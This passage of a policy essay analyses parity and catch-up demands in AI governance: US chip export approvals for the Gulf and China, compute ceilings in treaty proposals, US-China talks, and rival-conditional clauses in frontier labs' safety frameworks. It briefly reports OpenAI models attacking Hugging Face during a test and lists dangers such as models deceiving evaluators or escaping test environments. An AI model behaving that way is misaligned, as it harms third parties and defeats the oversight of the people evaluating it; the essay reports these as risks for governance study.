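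It is also uncertain how far the capped countries' demands were a response to other countries' better treatment. Before January 2025, companies in Poland, Portugal and Switzerland could generally buy these chips without an American licence. Their governments wanted that access back, and might have asked for it even without a list of favoured partners. The list mainly gave them an easy argument, since each could ask why Washington trusted an ally next door more than them.

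The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The official explanation therefore included the complaints about rank, but Nvidia and other American companies had also campaigned against the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to discard a policy it had inherited. Washington abolished the tier system for everyone instead of moving Poland or Portugal up within it.

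### Equal approvals in the Gulf

Washington then bargained with some large customers separately. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Of these, 100,000 would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its new GB300 chips for the first phase of a project by Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

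In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to both companies, with the same limit for each, the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. A GB300 performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Each company could therefore import more computing power than the withdrawn rule would have allowed most countries under their basic caps.

| Chips | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
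|---|---|---|
| Figure reported or announced in May 2025 | 100,000 a year | 18,000 in a first phase |
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 | 35,000 |

The equal figures look like the result of a Saudi demand for parity. Humain's allowance was nearly double its first announced order, while G42's was about a third of its expected share for one year. The approvals came during the crown prince's visit to Washington, when Saudi negotiators could easily have asked for what the UAE was getting.

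But the May figures are a poor baseline because one covers a year, the other covers a single construction phase, and neither was a government's minimum. The Commerce Department may have picked a manageable first batch for two companies that were new to its security and reporting requirements. It may also have chosen equal amounts to prevent a complaint, as the supplier S might. The department did not say in its announcement that either company had asked to match the other.

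The evidence lacks a document like Kissinger's advice to Ford, which gave the reason for demanding equal launchers. A Saudi request for fewer than 35,000 chips, raised after officials learned of G42's figure, would be persuasive, as would an Emirati demand that Humain receive no more than G42. Without such evidence, the approvals show only that the United States treated two customers alike, not whether either asked for equal treatment.

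The equal approvals in November also did not make the two countries equal overall. The reported plan for the UAE included some 400,000 chips a year for American companies, which would own the hardware but run it on Emirati soil. Humain is allowed to buy as many chips as G42, but Saudi officials could still see their country as far behind if they count all the chips in each country. As with the missiles in the 1970s, negotiators can make two countries equal by one measure and leave them unequal by another.

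### China's response to American permission and refusal

China has not acted as if it wanted the best allowance it could get. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The rule that followed in January 2026 set the 50% ratio described earlier. If a permitted quantity acted as a target, Chinese companies should have hurried to fill it, but they ordered few chips.

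Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and had discouraged some earlier purchases from Nvidia. Large orders of Nvidia chips would have helped China's AI developers in the short run, but they would have taken sales from its chipmakers and left the country dependent on permission that Washington could withdraw. American companies were already buying Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips, so even a full order of H200s would not have put Chinese buyers on equal terms.

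Weak Chinese demand for H200s is evidence against the idea that states always want as much as they are allowed. It is weaker evidence about whether China would insist on parity with the United States in a treaty, because a government can turn down an offer it considers second-rate and still care a great deal about equality.

Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips abroad without importing them. The US licensing rule of November 2026 restricted this by covering data centres that serve those companies. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, it did not ask for a higher threshold or for the terms that G42 and Humain had received.

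If China had asked for G42's terms, it would have accepted that Washington was entitled to decide how much computing power China may use, and the request would almost certainly have failed. China could also apply pressure in another way. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics, and the threat of losing them gave the United States a reason to bargain. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable leverage over the supply of chips. They offered investment, security guarantees and business for American companies, and they had more to gain than China did from citing a neighbor's terms.

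## Proposed limits on frontier AI and the claim to catch up first

The United States can limit other countries' access to chips without limiting its own companies. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, would restrict the United States too. Several research groups have suggested numerical limits for such a treaty. The same limit can affect two countries very differently, depending on how close each is to it. A country that has fallen behind may want time to catch up before it signs.

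### The numbers in published proposals

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of up to a thousand. Half of the proposals set no ceiling because they focus on verification and leave the number to negotiators. The two highest ceilings come from *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table compares each ceiling with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

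| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring from | Cap on processing speed | Ceiling relative to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | one quarter |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | 2.5 times |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 250 times |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 250 times |

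Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took slightly more compute than DeepSeek-R1, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under their own ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a new model on the scale of either. Both would fit under the other three ceilings. People could keep using the existing models, because the ban covers only new training.

The training compute of larger models is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models, because developers publish so little. A negotiator may therefore not know whether a ceiling of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP is above or below the compute used for a rival's best model, and so whether the rival could keep growing.

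The two proposals with a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would also let a follower catch up at very different speeds. A developer running its hardware nonstop at the speed limit would need a little over three years to reach the ceiling under *A Narrow Path*, but about four months under *Keep the Future Human*. A country that wanted to catch up might therefore care more about the speed limit than the ceiling.

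Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, since developers could otherwise keep improving existing models.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier drafted a treaty with a ban above an agreed threshold and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race. Parties could easily disagree about what that commitment means, because a country still below the threshold might think it had a right to build up to the limit, while its rival might call the same buildup racing.

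### Where the limit falls

Suppose A, the leader in the earlier example, has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and B's largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how large a model each could train under four rules, compared with its largest so far.

| Rule | A's new models | B's new models |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | up to 10 times as large | up to 100 times as large |
| Common ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP | no larger | up to 10 times as large |
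| Freeze at each side's present level | no larger | no larger |
| Common ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | at most a hundredth as large | at most a tenth as large |

A ceiling of 10²⁶ lets B catch up while A waits, but a freeze keeps B behind for as long as the agreement lasts. B therefore has good reason to respond to a proposed freeze by demanding parity, even if it does not want to overtake A.

Under the lowest ceiling, A has to scale back its training further than B does, but A would keep the 10²⁶ model it already has, and B could no longer train an equivalent. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, so B would have trouble catching up that way. They list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, which would stop American companies from extending that lead. China could still object that the agreement preserved America's advantage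 in models already in use.

B could avoid this by matching A's best model before signing. How long that would take depends mainly on whether A waits. Suppose B is six months behind and progresses 25% faster than A. If A keeps going, B needs two years to catch up, and by then both are two years beyond A's present level. A demand to catch up first would therefore raise the level at which both sides stopped, even if neither asked for a higher limit.

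If the leader, A, stopped and the follower, B, kept up its speed, B would need only about five months to catch up. But B might slow down if it had been learning much of what it knew from A. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that such a follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, or 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. B can therefore demand more chips instead of more time.

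The country that is ahead can make the opposite demand, that its lead be guaranteed. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028. It argued that the United States should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that this would also help the two countries discuss safety. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a 12-month lead would require China to fall further behind before any freeze began. If Washington insisted on such a lead and Beijing insisted on parity, neither would sign a freeze at present levels. However, Anthropic does not speak for the US government, and it did not present the lead as a condition for a treaty.

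### How the fear of disaster changes the terms

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead governments to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks. It also cites an opposing warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

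A joint moratorium means neither side has to stop alone, but the two sides still have to choose between a freeze, which keeps A ahead, and a tie. Their choice depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose that A would win a race with a probability of 70%, and that winning is worth 100 to either side, losing is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose also that a freeze is worth 80 to A and 40 to B, and a tie is worth 60 to each. If racing leads to catastrophe with probability c, it is worth 76(1 − c) to A and 44(1 − c) to B. A prefers a tie to racing only if c is above about 21%. B prefers even a freeze to racing if c is above about 9%.

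| Chance of catastrophe | Racing is worth to A | Racing is worth to B | Deals both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 42 | neither |
| 15% | 65 | 37 | freeze |
| 25% | 57 | 33 | freeze or tie |

At 15%, B has to accept the freeze, because A would rather race than accept a tie. At 25%, A would accept a tie if it had to, so B might get one by holding out. Greater fear makes an agreement easier to reach but also gives the two sides more to argue about.

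The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and B puts it at 5%, B would rather race than accept a freeze, and the only deal both would accept is a tie. The less worried side gets better terms, so each government has a reason to play down its fears. This makes it hard to tell whether a rival is unconcerned or just bargaining.

These values are invented, and a government that expected to win would want more than a tie. A government might also want an agreement and later break it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of a plan for such a deal argued that a state could gain power by developing AI beyond the agreed limit. If both countries became more afraid of AI, they might choose a lower limit and still be tempted to break it.

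### A ceiling that rises for both countries

That plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing chips into data centres that both could inspect.

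Under the plan, AI companies could keep training more capable models up to a ceiling that the two governments raised together and at the same rate. Everyone would have access to the resulting AIs. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause these increases at about the level of top human geniuses and use those AIs to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would agree partly because it was losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it.

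A reader who commented on the plan thought China would never accept a pause that kept its models a year behind America's, and would demand parity or at least the right to build up to it. The reader also asked whether the United States would then have used up its entire lead. One of the plan's authors said it would not, because by 2040 governments could be very confident that nobody was running a secret AI project. This answer addresses the risk that China might get ahead by cheating, but not the possibility that the agreement would let it catch up openly.

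Another reader gave the example of a pause at the level of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed both governments in spring 2026. China could still develop an equivalent, and the two countries would then be level. If the deal later collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, where only a few could have before.

The plan largely concedes parity in advance, since it sets a common ceiling and gives everyone access to the AIs. China would therefore have little reason to insist on catching up first, but American leaders might object. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that time to catch up and access to American algorithms are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman thinks verification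 cannot solve this problem, because verifying a division does not make it acceptable to a side that objects to it.

A critique published by Forethought also argued that Plan A would empower China. One reader of the critique suggested research into a deal that would preserve the current balance of power. Such a deal might be easier to sell in Washington, but China's objection to a freeze would apply again.

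Even a common ceiling on capability would leave the two countries unequal in other ways. In the plan's scenario, the United States has far more compute than China in 2029, so it could run many more copies of equally capable AIs. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The plan treats such a gap as a possible cause of another arms race, and would confine AI-driven growth to economic zones that all parties monitor. A demand for parity in capability could therefore lead to further demands over compute and growth rates.

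China might not want a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and says it may not grow. The critique also lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and suggests that a confident rising power may see little need for such an intrusive agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that the country that is behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

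### Who decides when the ceiling rises

The same critique quotes an episode from the plan that shows how the two governments might settle a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on a method that lets AIs keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

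Xi's condition is a form of matching, but it calls for matching restrictions, which both countries can accept without exceeding any total. The critique's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for reaching such a result. The plan assumes governments will ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power. Each side could also cripple the other's AI hardware if it was willing to lose its own. According to the critique, governments would want to know before signing how they could settle disagreements without disabling each other's hardware.

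One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought that open research and a mutual threat to hardware would be much better than the current situation, even without fixed procedures. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to adopt the plan.

A ceiling that rises repeatedly needs such a procedure more than a fixed one does. For each increase, the two sides have to agree on its timing and size, and either can ask for something in return. According to Friedman, the plan's own estimate is a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were spread evenly. The plan's estimate of the chance that Plan A happens at all is between 3% and 15%.

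Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and would allow the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. A council of two cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If other countries joined, they could break a tie, but the critic of Plan A doubts that either Washington or Beijing would give them that power.

### What Beijing and Washington have said

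China's demands in these plans are predictions, and Chinese officials' actual requests have been less specific. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, then turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing regarded as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

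In public accounts of the talks, China came closest to demanding to catch up first when its officials responded to a discussion of AI risks by bringing up the restrictions that were slowing their developers. But China had objected to those restrictions anyway, and the Americans had not announced a minimum for themselves that China could match. The case for a catch-up demand would be much stronger if China's complaints grew after Washington proposed a specific freeze, or if Beijing offered to accept a freeze in return for a stated number of chips.

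The same governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement did not depend on who had the better models, so neither side needed to catch up before accepting it. The same is true of the November 2026 understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. By September the two governments had agreed to hold them. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that month, and a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried by China Daily, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) then reported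 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a numerical ceiling or minimum. Even the channel for reporting AI incidents lacked a clear threshold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

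Bessent argued for keeping the American lead and the Chinese Commerce Ministry appealed to equality, but neither specified a quantity. Beijing had also accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). But a government that resents export controls might settle for looser ones, even if it remained somewhat behind.

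Unofficial Chinese texts are no more specific. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution. A document from the centre calls China and the United States "two major AI powers" and urges them to cooperate. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, people in China widely believe that American arguments about security hide a plan to contain the country's development. That belief might explain why China would reject a freeze, but the commentary is not a government statement.

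China and the United States agree more about the dangers themselves. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by a national technical committee, lists among its dangers models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access during training. The two governments could still use its list to draft a shared trigger based on capability. If the trigger required only testing or notification, it would raise the question of catching up less directly than a freeze would.

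Specific numbers might also come up first in private. American and Chinese experts, including former officials, regularly meet in informal "Track Two" talks. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, told KPBS that she and her colleagues had used these talks to suggest ideas for restoring military communications, and then negotiated over them through official channels. A Chinese expert could test a demand for parity in the same way, and outsiders might never hear of it.

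Friedman recommends starting with narrower agreements, such as reciprocal notifications, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. He would also consider loosening export controls if certain conditions were met. Loosening them would give China something it has already asked for, without requiring the two governments to agree on a permanent ratio. But more American chips would also help Chinese developers catch up, which would erode the lead Bessent wants to keep.

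## Safety thresholds that companies make conditional on rivals

The leading American AI developers have published thresholds for themselves, though neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a numerical threshold for a treaty. Some of these companies also say what they may do if a competitor ignores similar limits. Their policies are easier to study than diplomatic positions because the companies publish successive versions and often explain the changes.

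### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework specifies which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of danger. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

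A company that sets a safety threshold limits itself and asks nothing of anyone else, unless it says it will respect the threshold only if its rivals behave in a certain way. Companies with such conditions might claim from each other the freedom to develop AI with fewer safeguards. An upward ratchet would then be a series of relaxations, each justified by the one before.

### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

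In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards a "collective effort", but each company's promises applied regardless of what its rivals did.

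By the following spring, Anthropic and OpenAI both had similar exceptions. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers the case where a rival has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

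When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than that developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

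In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers rivals in its ordinary risk assessment. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, the company reasons that the extra risk from releasing its own model "is likely low". It can also judge its protection against theft adequate if that protection matches what others give comparable models. For models that could automate AI research, it can still compare security in this way, but it lists no allowance for rivals' weak safeguards in deployment decisions. It also notes that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

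The table compares these texts with Anthropic's current policy, which works differently.

| Text | What the rival does | What the company does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "May" adjust its requirements | Public admission, no meaningful added risk, safeguards stay more protective |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | "Might" lower its required safeguards | Acknowledges the overall risk and presses for regulation |
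| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Has a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | May count its own added risk as low | None specific to rivals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Has strong safeguards, or is well behind | "Will" delay its own work if necessary | Strong or clear evidence, and only for highly capable models |

OpenAI's exception requires a release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's 2025 footnote could apply to a model that a rival was still developing, so Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards based on a forecast.

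OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals also limits how far a ratchet could go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 50. OpenAI could come down to 55 but not to 45. If the rival had the same clause, it could not cite OpenAI's 55 to go below 50, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The clause therefore cannot make two companies undercut each other endlessly. But a third developer with a score of 30 could still bring OpenAI down to 35, so the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the others may relax. Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not include a promise to stay more protective than rivals.

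### Anthropic's new default

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to pause training a model that was about to pass a threshold if the required security was not ready. It dropped this unilateral pledge on 24 February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

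Anthropic's main reason was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not accusing any rival of behaving badly.

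Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risks, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

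Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more costly for Anthropic to introduce. The company would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to a highly capable model | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
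| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| The evidence is unclear | Pause until safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |
| One goes ahead without safeguards | May lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's old and new commitments differ most when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Anthropic was previously committed to pausing unless a rival misbehaved. It now commits to pausing only if its rivals are known to be careful or far behind, so it no longer has to pause when the evidence is unclear. In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic reserved the freedom to act without certain limits because rivals might be free of them, while its new promises offer restraint on the condition that rivals show it too.

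The offer's condition is also harder to meet than it may seem, because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor. If Anthropic had four close competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four. Anthropic has given up a promise to pause, but it says it remains free to do so in any circumstances.

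### Whether one company's change has led to another's

There is no clear case in which Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind made a threshold stricter or looser and gave a rival's change as the reason.

Anthropic's change log gives technical reasons for its revisions. In October 2024, for example, the company stopped treating AI systems' ability to copy themselves and survive on their own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the levels of ability it first had in mind did not require them. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to fit the threat better, and in July it redefined its threshold for automated research, which had proved hard to pin down. None of these entries cites a rival's threshold.

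Anthropic's decision of February 2026 comes closest to an example of matching. Anthropic moved away from a clear earlier position and cited competitors, but it referred to what competitors might do in general, not to a change by any particular company. Anthropic's footnote about rivals is probably older than the rival clause OpenAI published ten months before the decision, so OpenAI's clause is unlikely to have been the model for it. The log doesn't list the footnote as an addition in the revisions of March or May 2025.

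*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still preferred companies to be honest about the constraints they face. The published changes that followed mostly strengthened commitments. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for risks that appear before a model reaches its critical levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered this an improvement, although the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

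OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August. As background, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that during a test, OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for similar developments outside the company, but OpenAI's reasons came mainly from its own models.

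These moves are evidence against a quick race to the bottom after February. They are weaker evidence about what would happen later, because OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own policies already allowed them to relax their safeguards without citing Anthropic.

Companies copy each other's procedures and sometimes say so. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. A reporting format takes little effort to copy, but a stricter threshold could delay a product, so a company has more reason to wait and see whether its rivals adopt one too.

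### What a lone pause can achieve

Anthropic's defence of conditional promises is easiest to assess with a numerical example. Suppose that two developers, M and N, would each lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 10% if neither pauses, 8% if one pauses and 2% if both pause. A company that pauses alone loses business worth 5, while a joint pause costs each company 1.

If M pauses alone, it cuts its expected loss from a disaster by 2 but gives up 5, so it ends up 3 worse off. If N joins in, each cuts its expected loss by 8 and gives up 1, so each ends up 7 better off. M therefore expects to gain by pausing first only if it thinks N is more than 30% likely to follow.

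N's choice depends on how much it could win from M's customers. If it could win 4, N does slightly better by joining the pause, because joining cuts its expected loss by a further 6 and costs it 5 in all. If it could win 6, N would do better to carry on, and its promise to follow M would not be worth much unless someone could enforce it.

The objection to conditional promises applies even when N would follow. Both companies then prefer a joint pause to a race, but if each has promised to stop only once it has strong evidence about the other, both may keep racing. Each can truthfully say that it is ready to stop and is waiting for its rival. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead partly answers this objection, because Anthropic would move first. The promise would have little effect in a close race, where Anthropic could not be sure that its rivals were far behind.

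OpenAI paused some work on its own in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August the company stopped internal activities with Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, and that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a pause in response.

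This weakens the claim that a company can never risk stopping first, but OpenAI had an unusually direct reason to stop. Its own models had already caused an incident, so a pause could remove much of the immediate danger whatever its rivals did. In the example, M would pause alone if that cut the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. The argument for waiting for rivals is stronger when the danger comes from the whole industry and when the pause would have to last months or years.

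### Offers to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned in a report that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. According to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from China's Fudan University, Anthropic wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to act under the same conditions, with effective verification. In practice, both American and Chinese developers would have to take part.

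The proposal got little support. The Trump administration did not endorse it, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, suggested that Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its position. One industry analyst asked whether Anthropic hoped to freeze the market while it was well placed or to slow its competitors while it caught up. A Chinese negotiator could ask a similar question about an American proposal for a freeze between states.

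Five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's analysis treats this as inconsistent with the call for a pause. Anthropic had offered to stop only if others did, so it broke no promise, but the release illustrates how little a conditional offer constrains the company making it when nobody accepts.

In July, employees of rival companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list of signatories from 28 July, posted by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen.

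Signing together let senior people at competing companies support a slower pace without any of them going first. But they asked for the ability to slow down and did not commit their employers to using it. Support was also uneven, with Anthropic employees making up 47% of the signatories and Google employees 17%. The four most common employers were all American.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, then tried to turn "pacing" into a policy. It proposed thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further research safer. It could keep earning money from its models while it slowed the riskiest research. In the example, this would reduce the 5 that M loses by pausing.

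IFP also wanted policies that did not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. It thought specific thresholds might help people who disagree about the danger reach a compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research dramatically gives up little by accepting a threshold they expect no company to reach. But IFP did not propose a number. It also recommended tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which could make it harder to persuade China to accept the same thresholds.

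A national law could remove the need to wait for domestic rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold and that the government be able to block models with unacceptable risks. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, whether or not they had agreed to anything.

OpenAI has since also proposed common thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before taking a model past the next one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December. OpenAI argued, much as Anthropic had in February, that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. It suggested that the first check cover how well people can monitor a model, and that developers measure progress partly by how well their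 models predict text. It did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check, so its rivals have no specific figure to accept or reject yet.

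## How verification changes the response

Even if rivals agreed on a threshold, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Fear of hidden chips can lead a rival to ask for more than equality, and it can also set off a series of rising demands.

Suppose A and B want only to match each other, but neither can count the other's chips. A asks for 40 of the 100 units. B fears that A could have 10% more than it admits, so B asks for 44. A has the same fear about B and asks for 48.4, and B then asks for 53.2. B is now asking for more than half of the total, and the two latest demands add up to 101.6 units, which is more than the 100 available.

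In the Richardson model, the 10% margin gives each side a response strength of 1.1, so the demands never settle. If better measurement cut the margin to 2%, the demands would rise more slowly, passing 50 only on the twelfth reply. If only A could count the other side's chips exactly, and so asked only to match B while B still added 10%, the demands would pass 50 on the fifth reply. If both could count exactly, B would answer 40 with 40, and the demands would stay there.

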